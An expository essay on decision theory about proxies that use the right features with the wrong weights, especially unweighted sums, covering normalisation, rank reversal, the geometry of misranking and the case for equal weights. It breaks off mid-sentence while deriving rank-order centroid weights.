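# Proxies with the right features and the wrong weights: using an unweighted sum in place of a weighted one

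## Proxies, features, weights and units

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of what they value, usually because what they value is hard to measure or write down. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and someone who wants to be healthy may count steps. Proxies often go wrong by leaving something out, as a step count leaves out sleep and diet. But a proxy can include everything that matters and still rank options wrongly, because it combines the parts in the wrong proportions. The simplest such proxy is a sum in which every part counts the same.

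In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth defines true utility as a function that gives how good each option is for the person whose values count. Its inputs are features, the measurable properties on which an option's goodness depends. A proxy is any function that someone uses in place of true utility to rank options, choose among them or hand out rewards. In Neth's example, true utility is αx + βy, where x and y are features and α and β are weights. The weight α is the amount by which true utility rises when x rises by one unit. A person who has no idea what α and β are uses x + y instead, which is an unweighted sum because every weight is set to one.

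Suppose true utility is 3x + y and the proxy is x + y. Option A has 2 units of x and 5 of y, and option B has 4 of x and 2 of y.

| Option | x | y | Proxy (x + y) | True utility (3x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

Anyone who chooses by the proxy takes A and gets a true utility of 11, when B would have given 14. The proxy includes both features and counts both in the right direction, but it gets the trade-off rate wrong. This rate is the ratio of two weights, and it determines how much of one feature makes up for losing a unit of another. One unit of x makes up for three lost units of y in true utility, but for only one in the proxy. Moving from A to B adds two units of x and removes three of y, which raises true utility by 3 and lowers the proxy by 1.

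A proxy may instead leave out a feature, for example by ranking the options by y alone. Neth calls this a subset proxy and distinguishes it from the unweighted sum.

Only the ratios between weights affect a ranking. Neth points out that decision theorists normally take a utility function to be unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant makes no substantive difference. For example, 3x + y and 30x + 10y + 7 rank all options in the same order. Likewise, x + y and 5x + 5y give the same ranking as each other. "Unweighted" therefore means "equally weighted", and a misweighted proxy is one that uses the same features as true utility with different relative weights.

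### Equal weights in which units?

A weight is an amount of utility per unit of a feature, so it changes when the unit does. Suppose x in the running example is a length in yards. If we measure it in feet instead, option A has 6 feet of x and option B has 12, and the weight on x falls from 3 to 1 because a foot is a third of a yard. True utility has not changed, and the unweighted sum now equals it, at 11 for A and 14 for B. Any weighted sum with positive weights can be made unweighted in this way, by choosing suitable units. An unweighted sum is therefore not well defined until the units are fixed.

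In real data, whoever designed the measurement usually chose the units. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes considers two applicants to graduate school. One has a Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score of 750 and an undergraduate grade point average (GPA) of 3.3. The other has a GRE score of 680 and a GPA of 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the applicant with the higher test score ranks first. Dawes says that viable applicants have GRE scores from 500 to 800 and GPAs from 3.0 to 4.0, so two applicants' sums can differ by up to 300 points because of the test but by at most one point because of grades. In a footnote, Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to weight such features equally without first standardising them.

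We can now rescale each feature using those ranges, by subtracting the bottom of the range and dividing by its width. The applicant with the higher test score gets 0.83 for the GRE and 0.30 for grades, a total of 1.13. The applicant with the better grades gets 0.60 and 0.70, a total of 1.30, and ranks higher.

Both totals are unweighted sums, but a grade point counts as much as one GRE point in the raw sum and as much as 300 in the rescaled sum. One applicant leads by 70 GRE points and the other by 0.4 of a grade point, so their ranking reverses at 175 GRE points per grade point (70 ÷ 0.4). Neither 1 nor 300 is based on evidence about who does well in graduate school or on what the admissions committee wants.

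Units affect unaided judgment too. Two studies in *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other* found that expressing a feature in larger numbers, such as a price per year instead of per month, systematically changes the weight people give it. For their trade-offs to stay consistent, people would have to give each dollar of the yearly price one-twelfth the weight they give each dollar of the monthly price.

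### Standardising and scaling by range

Analysts commonly remove units in one of two ways. To standardise a feature, they subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To scale by range (also called min–max scaling), they subtract the feature's lowest value and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest values, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. After either treatment, it no longer matters whether x was in yards or feet.

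Scaling features by their range or standard deviation also sets the trade-off rates between them. If a feature has weight α in its natural unit and a range of R units, its weight on the 0-to-1 scale is α × R, because one step on that scale covers the whole range. An unweighted sum of range-scaled features therefore has the right trade-off rates only if α × R is the same for every feature, meaning that going from worst to best is worth the same on each. For standardised features, the standard deviation replaces R, so a one-standard-deviation difference must be worth the same on each. Either condition might hold in a given case, but the scaling doesn't guarantee it.

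Standardising and scaling by range can also imply different trade-offs between indicators. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) teaches officials how to build composite indices, and its *Normalisation* uses real indicators of education and skills as examples. School test scores range from about 437 to 524, with a standard deviation of 23.4. High computer skills range from 7 to 46, with a standard deviation of 7.9. After standardising, the two indicators have the same variance but different spans, with test scores covering 3.7 standard deviations and computer skills 4.9. These figures imply that one point of computer skills is worth about 3.0 test points under standardising and about 2.2 under scaling by range. A country that is strong in computer skills would therefore do better in the index if its designers standardised. Outliers are a problem for both methods. The JRC's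 *Normalization* (2018) warns about them for standardised scores, and range scaling is even more sensitive to them because its divisor depends only on the two most extreme options.

Because of that exposure, adding one applicant can reverse the order of two others. Suppose the admissions committee takes its ranges from the applications it has received, with GRE scores from 500 to 800 and GPAs from 3.0 to 4.0. The applicant with the better grades leads, 1.30 to 1.13. Then someone applies with an ordinary GRE score and a GPA of 2.0. Nobody would admit this person, but the GPA range is now two points wide, so each tenth of a grade point counts half as much as before. The applicant with the better grades now scores 1.45, behind the one with the higher test score at 1.48. The order changed because the new application cut the implied rate from 300 GRE points per grade point to 150, which is below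 the turning point of 175.

Options A and B from the running example show the same dependence more clearly. When they are the only options, scaling by range gives each a 1 on its better feature and a 0 on its worse one, so they tie however large the gaps are. Adding a third option that has no chance of winning breaks the tie. B leads 1.4 to 1 if the third option is at (2, 0), and A leads 1.5 to 1 if it is at (0, 2).

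Decision analysts call this rank reversal, and still study it. *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS* (Shyur and Shih, 2024) analyses it mathematically for TOPSIS, a popular method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal one. Standardising doesn't prevent rank reversal, because a new option also shifts the mean and standard deviation. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance helps. The Government Analysis Function's guide for British civil servants, *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), distinguishes a local scale, whose ends are the best and worst options available, from a global scale, whose ends the analyst sets independently of the options. On a global scale, adding an option doesn't change the scores of the others, but the analyst's choice of ends still sets the trade-off rate.

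### Weights and ranges

An analyst who thinks that some features matter more than others can weight the rescaled features, but the weights then have to depend on the range of each feature. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) illustrates this with a person choosing an apartment who values a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as a cut in the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 100 points, and the $20 comes to 10 points of rent while the 10 miles come to 50 points of distance. Rent then needs five times the weight of distance for the two cuts to have equal value. If 15 and 5 miles had instead been the worst and best distances available, the same 10 miles would have covered all 100 points, and rent would have needed ten times the weight, even though the person's tastes were the same.

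For features whose value rises in a straight line, the general rule is to multiply the old weight by the new range over the old range, then rescale all the weights to sum to one. The weight in natural units, which reflects the person's values, does not change. James Shanteau (1980) argues for the same reason in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making* that nobody can interpret a weight apart from the scale it multiplies. He quotes the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa, who deny that such constants show the relative importance of features at all.

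Ignoring the rule can lead to bad choices. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Scaling by range spreads that $200 difference over the full 0-to-10 scale. The cheapest car then scores 7.0 against 4.1 and 3.0 for the others (Monat prints the last figure as 0.3, an arithmetical slip), although it is worst or joint worst on everything except price. The weight of 0.7 made sense for car prices in general, which Monat takes to span $8,000. Once Monat adjusts the weights to the actual ranges, price has a weight of 0.18 and the most expensive car scores highest. British government guidance, in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), forbids analysts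 to derive weights from importance alone. It prescribes swing weighting, in which people judge how much the step from worst to best on one feature matters compared with the same step on another.

Left to themselves, people mostly do not adjust their weights when a feature's range changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the features of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant, then changed the range of one feature and asked for the weights again, with explicit instructions to take ranges into account. Of 40 revised weights from 20 usable participants, one was correct, and barely half moved in the right direction. The required changes were small, so random error could have hidden some real sensitivity. A second experiment ruled out that explanation. Students were told that someone regarded mileage as twice as important as a car's weight, which gives weights of 0.667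 and 0.333, and that every car's mileage had then doubled. The correct new weights were 0.8 and 0.2. Of the 34 students who got the plainer version of the question, 24 said that nothing should change, and five gave the correct figures.

Later work found that the wording of the question matters a lot. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of asking and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to range. Swing weights and explicit trade-off judgments responded, but less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, Monat reports an average of 0.34 for that study. For Fischer's, the figures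 are 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. In Monat's car example, even an adjustment of 0.62 is not enough to change the winner, and the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that confusion did not fully explain their students' judgments. People who call price important may already have a plausible range of prices in mind, and see no reason to revise the judgment because of three particular cars. Beattie and Baron's results, as Monat describes them, fit this reading. Weights clearly followed the range in only one of their six experiments, which used made-up scales that participants could not connect to anything they knew. Monat concludes that analysts should let people keep their importance weights and put the features on global scales to match. When 42 people tried both methods on three cars, six of them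 ranked the cheapest car above the middle one with swing weights, and none did with global scales. Monat counts those six as errors, but a buyer could reasonably give up one mile per gallon and one point of style to save $100. Von Nitzsch and Weber had also found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the rest. Monat replies that they never asked for the ends of a truly global scale.

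## What a proxy with the wrong weights gets wrong

Suppose the units of each feature are fixed. Let true utility be a weighted sum of n features, with weights w₁ to wₙ, and let the proxy be a sum of the same features with weights v₁ to vₙ. The proxy is misweighted exactly when no positive number k makes every v equal to k times the matching w. An unweighted sum gives every feature a weight of 1, so it is misweighted unless the true weights are all positive and equal.

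A ranking depends only on differences between options. If moving from one option to another changes each feature i by dᵢ, true utility changes by the sum of wᵢdᵢ and the proxy by the sum of vᵢdᵢ. If the two sets of weights are proportional, these changes always have the same sign, so the rankings agree.

If the proxy's weights are not proportional to the true weights, some exchange of features raises true utility and lowers the proxy. With true utility 3x + y and the proxy x + y, this happens when someone gains a unit of x and gives up between one and three units of y. The move from A to B in the running example gave up one and a half units of y per unit of x. Outside that range the two functions agree. Giving up half a unit of y for a unit of x raises both, and giving up four units lowers both. A proxy with badly wrong weights can still rank a whole set of options correctly, as long as no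 two of them differ by an exchange within the range where the functions disagree.

### Dominated options and wrong signs

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The dominating option therefore scores higher under any sum with positive weights, including an unweighted one. So the option with the highest unweighted sum always lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates.

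Dawes describes a case from Denver in which two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, used equal weights to help choose a handgun bullet for the city's police. Ballistics experts had rated the available bullets for how well they stopped an attacker and how much harm they were likely to do. Only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, so, as Dawes points out, any weighting would have led to one of those eight. (Strictly, this requires weights with the right signs.)

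The guarantee is limited because the frontier can include options with low true utility. Suppose the running example has a third option, C, with 3.9 units of x and 1.9 of y. B dominates C, so C is not on the frontier. The proxy still ranks A first, even though A has a true utility of only 11 and C has 13.6.

A weight with the wrong sign removes even this guarantee. Suppose y is noise, so that true utility is 3x − y, but the proxy is still x + y. A quiet option with 3 units of x and 1 of y has a true utility of 8 and a proxy score of 4. A noisy option with 2 units of x and 5 of y has a true utility of 1 and a proxy score of 7. The proxy ranks the noisy option higher, even though the quiet one is better in both respects.

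The sign of a weight is easy to get wrong when all the features look like scores. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) considers predicting from a personality test whether doctors will diagnose a psychiatric patient as psychotic or neurotic. A diagnosis of psychosis is more likely when the patient's schizophrenia and paranoia scores are higher and the depression score is lower, so adding up the three raw scores would count depression in the wrong direction. Even when Dawes tested sums with random weights, he first made sure that each feature had the right sign.

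For some features, neither a positive nor a negative weight is right over the whole range. A warmer room, for example, is better only up to a point. Dawes notes that the value of such features usually has a single peak, and that converting raw units into units of worth solves the problem. For room temperature, one could give a negative weight to the number of degrees from the ideal.

### The angle between two sets of weights

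We can measure how wrong a set of weights is by drawing weights as arrows. The weights (3, 1) give an arrow that goes 3 units along the x-axis and 1 unit up the y-axis, and equal weights give an arrow along the diagonal. Multiplying the weights by a positive number changes an arrow's length but not its direction, so only the angle θ between the two arrows matters.

The cosine of θ is the sum of the true weights divided by √n times the length of their arrow. Dividing top and bottom by n turns this into the mean of the weights over the square root of their mean square. The mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so for weights with a positive mean

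cos θ = 1/√(1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the true weights divided by their mean. Put more simply, tan θ = CV. The weights 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so their CV is 0.5 and θ is 26.6°.

The angle also gives the share of pairs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. We can draw the difference between two options as a third arrow. True utility rises along the arrow if the arrow is within 90° of the true weights, and the proxy rises if the arrow is within 90° of the proxy's weights. Only one of them rises when the arrow falls in either of two opposite wedges, each θ wide. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the proxy therefore misranks 2θ/360°, or θ/180°, of pairs. For the weights (3, 1), that is about 15%, or one pair in seven. The formula holds for any number of features,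 because only the part of the difference that lies in the plane of the two weight arrows affects either sum.

The last row of the table below uses the weights from an experiment in which people learned to price diamonds by four features (John and von Winterfeldt, 1982, *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*).

| True weights | CV | Angle from equal weights | Share of pairs misranked |
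|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.33 | 18.4° | 10% |
| 3, 1 | 0.50 | 26.6° | 15% |
| 10, 1 | 0.82 | 39.3° | 22% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.45 | 24.1° | 13% |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.71 | 35.6° | 20% |

If the true weights are all positive, an unweighted sum of two features misranks fewer than a quarter of pairs, however unequal the weights are, because the angle between the weighted and unweighted sums stays below 45°. With ten features the limit is about 40%, and it approaches 50% as the number of features grows. If a true weight is negative, the error can exceed these limits. For example, the angle between 3x − y and x + y is 63.4°, so the proxy misranks 35% of pairs. The angle between x − y and x + y is 90°, so the proxy does no better than chance.

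The share θ/180° applies to any two sets of weights. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate .80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and standardised. Under those conditions the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, so the angle is 36.9° and the two sums disagree on about 20% of pairs.

When the proxy misranks two options, their true utilities tend to be close relative to how much the options differ. The arrow from one option to the other lies within θ of a right angle to the true weights, where θ is the angle between the true weights and the proxy's. The gap in true utility is therefore at most sin θ times the largest gap that an arrow of that length could produce. For the true weights (3, 1), the limit is 45% of that largest gap, which can still be a serious loss if the options are far apart.

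All these shares depend on the assumption that differences are equally likely to point in any direction. This holds when the features are independent and normally distributed with equal standard deviations. Correlations between features violate the assumption and can make the share larger or smaller.

### Other simplified forms

Neth treats the unweighted sum as one example of a proxy that has the right features and a simpler mathematical form than true utility. Some other ways of simplifying the form produce errors that no choice of weights can correct.

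One mistake is to leave out an interaction, where the value of one feature depends on the level of another. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, uses the example of left and right shoes. Five of each are worth having, while ten left shoes or ten right shoes alone are worth almost nothing. But a weighted sum always scores the five pairs exactly halfway between the ten left shoes and the ten right ones, so it can never score the pairs above both. Fischer's remedy is to redefine the feature as the number of pairs. He argues that with suitably chosen features, a sum is appropriate for most decisions whose consequences are certain. The main condition is that a person's preferences over some of the features do not depend on the levels of the rest. Each feature's contribution to the sum may still need to follow a curve instead of a straight line.

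John and von Winterfeldt show that how well a sum substitutes for an interaction depends on the options being compared. In a weighted sum, the trade-off rate between features is the same for all options, but in the multiplicative functions they study, it changes from one option to the next. For example, in x + y − xy, with both features running from 0 to 1, a high level of one feature makes the other less necessary. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, a small gain in x is worth 0.89 times as much as the same gain in y, which is close to the equal rate of an unweighted sum. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, it is worth five times as much. A sum therefore works well for poor options but badly for good ones. The pattern reverses when the features reinforce each other.

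Using a linear proxy when returns diminish has a similar effect. If true utility is √x + √y, each extra unit of a feature adds less than the one before. With 1 unit of x and 9 of y, a small increase in x is worth three times as much as the same increase in y, and with 9 of x and 1 of y it is worth a third as much. The proxy x + y has the right trade-off rate only where x equals y. It also gives (10, 0) and (5, 5) the same score, although their true utilities are 3.2 and 4.5.

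A pass mark replaces a gradual scale with two outcomes, pass and fail. If the pass mark is 60, scores of 61 and 95 count the same, while 59 fails and 60 passes. In effect, a difference between two scores has zero weight unless it crosses the pass mark.

The opposite mistake is to use a sum when true utility is a step. For example, a candidate might be suitable only if two abilities both reach a minimum. A sum lets a surplus of one ability make up for a shortage of the other, when in fact it can't. Dawes calls this the most nonlinear case possible with two features when more of either never makes an option worse. But he and Mark Gold found that as the measurements get noisier, the best boundary between accepting and rejecting becomes smoother and eventually close to a straight line. When a candidate's test scores are only slightly above both minimums, one of the true abilities may well be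 too low, and a higher score on either test makes that less likely. This is a reason to add up noisy scores, even though the abilities themselves aren't interchangeable.

### The ellipse experiment

An early experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961) measured how well a sum can stand in for an interaction. Their paper, *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, proposed that people tell computers how they want decisions made and then let the computers make them. In the experiment, as Dawes describes it, participants estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and grayness, and learned the true value after each estimate. The experimenters computed that value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the three features.

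The participants' estimates correlated .84 with the true values on average, and an equal-weight sum correlated .97. Dawes also reports .97 for the best possible linear model, so better weights could hardly have improved the sum. The remaining error came from its linear form.

The formula explains most of this success. An extra unit of size adds j + k to the value, so the weight on size varies with the other two features but is never negative. If the three features vary independently and evenly between zero and the same maximum, the correlation between i + j + k and ij + jk + ik is .96. But if they ranged from −1 to 1, the correlation would be zero, because more of a feature would lower the value whenever the other two added up to a negative number. Dawes accordingly limits his case for linear models to conditionally monotone relationships, in which more of a feature always changes the outcome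 in the same direction, whatever the other features are.

Even a correlation of .97 leaves some clear errors. An ellipse with levels (3, 3, 3) has a sum of 9 and a true value of 27. One with levels (9, 1, 1) has a higher sum, 11, but a true value of only 19. Changing the weights can correct this pair, but any set of positive weights that does so will score (1, 9, 1) or (1, 1, 9) above (3, 3, 3), and both of those ellipses also have a true value of 19.

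### Misweighting, ontology and scope

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for what it does, face the same problem when they write a reward function. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine faulty reward functions and sorted them into three classes, which they explain using road traffic.

- **Misweighting:** the proxy covers the same goals as the true reward but gives them different relative importance. If the true reward combines commuting time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, a proxy may penalise acceleration too little.
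- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The class of a proxy depends partly on how its designer lists the features. If speed on highways and speed on local streets are separate features, the scope error is leaving one of them out. The ontological example can also become an error of form. Suppose ten cars each travel 10 km, nine at 60 km/h and one at 30 km/h. Their average speed is 57 km/h and their average journey takes 11 minutes. If the nine speed up to 70 km/h and the other slows to 5 km/h, average speed rises to 63.5 km/h, but the average journey takes almost 20 minutes. Both measures use the same ten speeds, but journey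 time is a nonlinear function of speed, and average speed treats it as linear.

Pan and colleagues have no separate category for proxies that leave out a goal. One of their proxies, for a simulated epidemic, counts health and economic costs but ignores political cost. They label it ontological, but it would fit equally well under misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero. In Neth's terms, it is a subset proxy.

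Giving a feature a weight of nearly zero can amount to omitting it, depending on how much the feature varies. Suppose true utility is 3x + y and the proxy is x + 0.001y. This proxy is misweighted, while x alone is a subset proxy. If x comes in whole units and y varies by less than 1,000, the two proxies agree on every pair of options that differ in x, and the small weight only breaks ties. Breaking ties still has some value, because someone who ranks by x alone may pick a dominated option from among those with the most x. If y can vary by a million, the same weight can offset a gain of hundreds of units of x.

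Omitting a feature can misrank fewer pairs than giving it equal weight. When the true weights on x and y are (3, 1), a proxy that omits y is at an angle of 18.4° to the true weights and misranks 10% of pairs, while equal weights misrank 15%. Under the assumption of equal directions, omitting y misranks fewer pairs whenever the true weight on x is more than about 2.4 times the weight on y.

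## Reasons to use equal weights when the true weights are unknown

These error rates compare a proxy with known true weights. People who use equal weights usually don't know the true ones, so the fair comparison is with their other options, such as guessing, asking or relying on intuition.

### Averaging over the possible weights

Suppose someone has to choose between options A and B from the running example and thinks true utility is equally likely to be 3x + y or x + 3y.

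| Option | If true utility is 3x + y | If true utility is x + 3y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 5) | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| B (4, 2) | 14 | 10 | 12 |

A has the higher expected utility, so it is the better choice given what the person knows, even if true utility turns out to be 3x + y. The average of the two functions is 2x + 2y, which ranks all options in the same order as x + y.

The general argument has three premises:

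1. True utility is a weighted sum of the features.
2. Someone who is unsure of the weights should choose the option with the highest expected utility.
3. The person knows nothing that distinguishes the features, so swapping any two of them would leave the person's beliefs about the weights unchanged.

By the first premise, an option's expected utility is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its expected weight. By the third, the expected weights are all equal. So the unweighted sum ranks options by expected utility, and someone who can't learn more makes no mistake by using it.

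Without the first premise, the conclusion can fail even if nothing distinguishes the features. Suppose the unknown numbers are exponents, and true utility is equally likely to be x^0.8 · y^0.2 or x^0.2 · y^0.8. An option at (8, 8) then has an expected utility of 8, and one at (1, 16) has an expected utility of about 5.5. But the unweighted sum ranks (1, 16) higher, by 17 to 16.

The third premise depends on the units, since weights that are equal when x is measured in yards are unequal when it is measured in feet. It also depends on how the features are divided. In 1977 the Los Angeles school district asked the decision analyst Ward Edwards for a way to evaluate desegregation plans. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) describes the resulting tree of values, which had four levels and 144 items at the bottom. The smallest branch had two values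 and the largest had 14. If each of those values had counted the same, the largest branch would have had seven times the weight of the smallest. Edwards thought 144 items were far too many but could not remove any without offending one of the interested parties. Equal weights on the items would have rewarded groups for getting more of their concerns listed. Equal weights on the main branches would have avoided this, but an analyst can't choose between the levels on the basis of ignorance alone.

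### Which scale to average on

The argument has a further difficulty when a person is uncertain about the trade-off rate. Suppose α/β is equally likely to be 4 or 1/4. The expected weights then depend on which quantity we hold fixed when we turn each rate into a pair of weights, even though the two possible rates seem to treat x and y alike.

| What we hold fixed | Possible weights (α, β) | Expected weights | Better option |
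|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | (4, 1) or (0.25, 1) | (2.125, 1) | B |
| α = 1 | (1, 0.25) or (1, 4) | (1, 2.125) | A |
| α + β = 1 | (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | A |

The person's beliefs about the trade-off rate are the same in every row, yet the choice between A and B changes. A trade-off rate determines how a utility function ranks options, but not how large the differences in utility between them are. The functions 4x + y and x + 0.25y rank all options identically, but the differences are four times as large in the first. This doesn't matter when there is only one function, but when we average two, the one with larger differences has more influence on the result. Switching from β = 1 to α = 1 divides 4x + y by 4 and multiplies 0.25x + y by 4, so the influence of the latter relative to the former grows by a factor of 16.

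The same problem arises when the two functions belong to two people, because adding their utilities requires a common scale. Neth notes that if the features are different people's well-being, positing a single true utility function assumes that this problem is already solved.

A defender of equal weights can reply that fixing β = 1 contradicts the third premise, because it assumes that we know what a unit of y is worth and are unsure only about x. Any normalisation that treats the two features alike gives equal expected weights. For example, if we require α × β = 1, the possible weights are (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and both expected weights are 1.25.

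I think this reply works, but it makes the third premise more demanding. The person must be equally ignorant about the features and must also think that the stakes are the same whichever feature matters more. The second condition often fails when a choice involves money. Suppose y is measured in dollars, and a buyer knows what a dollar is worth but thinks a unit of x is equally likely to be worth $4 or 25 cents. The expected value of a unit is then $2.125, but a buyer who used equal weights would mistakenly refuse to pay more than $1 for it.

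### Settling a disagreement: the Denver bullets

Equal weights can also be a compromise when people agree on the features but disagree about how much each matters. The best-known case is the Denver bullet choice from the previous section, which Dawes used to argue for simple sums.

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they said too often left a person able to fire back. The chief recommended hollow-point bullets. Supporters said these flatten on impact, so they stop people more effectively, penetrate less and are less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that the bullets were outlawed "dum-dums" that caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (Denver Public Library, 1974) would have banned them. The city held public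 hearings, and both sides looked to ballistics experts for support.

Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought that the two sides were mixing up questions of fact and value. By arguing for or against particular bullets, policymakers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts, and the ballistics experts were acting as policymakers. The researchers separated the two jobs. They first asked policymakers what mattered in a bullet and arrived at three features:

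- **Stopping effectiveness:** the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire.
- **Serious injury:** the probability that the bullet would seriously injure the person hit.
- **Harm to bystanders:** the probability that it would hurt someone else.

Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on the three features without having to say which bullet was best. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depended on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depended more on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet could be better at stopping people without causing more injury or more harm to bystanders.

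The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet with the highest total was better than the standard bullet on all three features and less likely to injure than the chief's hollow-point. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

Equal weights were only part of the reason for the agreement. Rating the features separately made it possible, by showing that effectiveness and safety conflicted less than people had supposed. The new bullet dominated the old one, so any positive weights would have favoured it. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets on the Pareto frontier.

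Equal weights were not neutral in that choice either. The ratings for injury and bystander harm rose and fell together, so adding all three ratings gave safety nearly twice the weight of stopping effectiveness. The police could have objected that this favoured their opponents. Treating injury and bystander harm as one feature would have been just as equal, and might have led to a different bullet.

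*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) lists lessons that Adelman later drew from the Denver study and similar ones, including that policymakers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones. Weights are value judgments, so by this rule the policymakers should choose them, but in Denver the analysts proposed them. The best defence of this is that the policymakers knew what they were accepting.

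When people disagree about the weights, an analyst can average their weights instead of using equal ones. Stillwell and Edwards describe ten nuclear specialists from eight countries who weighted seven features of possible waste disposal sites. The specialists disagreed considerably, with correlations between pairs of specialists' weights averaging .39 and going as low as −.27. Yet equal weights would have discarded what they had in common, because their average weights, adjusted for the range of each feature, were far from equal. Distance from natural resources had a weight of .267, and transport distance had .055.

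### Having nothing to fit the weights to

Regression can find the weights that best predict an outcome in past cases, but only if the outcome can be measured. Dawes points out that a graduate school may want students who will achieve something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody has defined precisely. Even with a definition, the school would have to wait at least 20 years after its students graduated to measure it.

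An admissions committee that doesn't know the true weights may still know which features matter and in which direction. Dawes suggests that success probably increases with intelligence, past accomplishment and the ability to "snow one's colleagues", and that applicants' files contain a rough measure of each, in test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. The committee can standardise these measures and add them up, which Dawes argues is better than going back to unaided intuition.

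Much of the evidence that simple sums beat intuition comes from outcomes that researchers could measure within a few years, such as grades. Critics suggested that intuition might do better at predicting important long-term outcomes. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder to predict by any method, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should lose more accuracy than intuition. He added that the critics had not produced an example in 25 years. This is a good reply to people who prefer intuition, but it doesn't show that equal weights are better than other weights.

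One way to get weights without outcome data is to fit a linear model to an expert's past judgments and use the model's weights. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. In the five studies that Dawes compares, equal weights did better than these models on average.

If the weights express what someone wants rather than what predicts success, another way to find them is to ask that person, who is the authority on them. Stillwell and Edwards acknowledge that this requires people to know their preferences and be able to put numbers on them. They cite two experiments in which researchers trained people to use a known set of weights and then asked them to describe those weights. The stated weights led to much the same predictions as weights inferred statistically from people's judgments. So the lack of a measurable outcome is a stronger reason to use equal weights when forecasting than when expressing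 values.

### Cost and transparency

Using equal weights saves the time it would take to elicit the true ones. In Los Angeles, eight individuals and one group had to judge the relative importance of items throughout the tree, and a full set had more than 150 weights. People may not even have exact weights to report. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, cite earlier researchers who thought that exact weights require a precision that doesn't exist in people's minds. Neth makes a similar practical point about proxies in general, that they let us make decisions when our true values are too complicated to measure.

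An explicit sum is also easy to inspect. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to decide which departments would lose fellowships, based on explicit measures including departmental merit and need. Colleagues told him "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had concluded that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

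A formula with weights of 3, 2 and 1 is as easy to publish and check as one with equal weights, so transparency is a reason to publish a formula but doesn't favor equal weights. Equal weights can even hide value judgments, because nobody seems to have decided what matters more, when in fact someone did by choosing the features and their scales. Equal weights do save effort, but that saving has to be compared with the effort of asking for a little information, and people can often rank features much more easily than they can weight them.

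### What a ranking of the features adds

Suppose we know only that the first of three features has the largest weight and the third has the smallest. The weights are positive and add up to one. Every set of weights that fits this description is a mixture of three extreme cases:

- All the weight is on the first feature: (1, 0, 0).
- The first two features share it equally: (1/2, 1/2, 0).
- All three share it equally: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

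If we plot the possible weights, these cases are the corners of a triangle. If every point in the triangle is equally likely, the expected weights are at its centre, or centroid, which is the average of the corners. The first weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = .61, the second is (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = .28, and the third is (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = .11. For n features, the weight of the feature ranked k is

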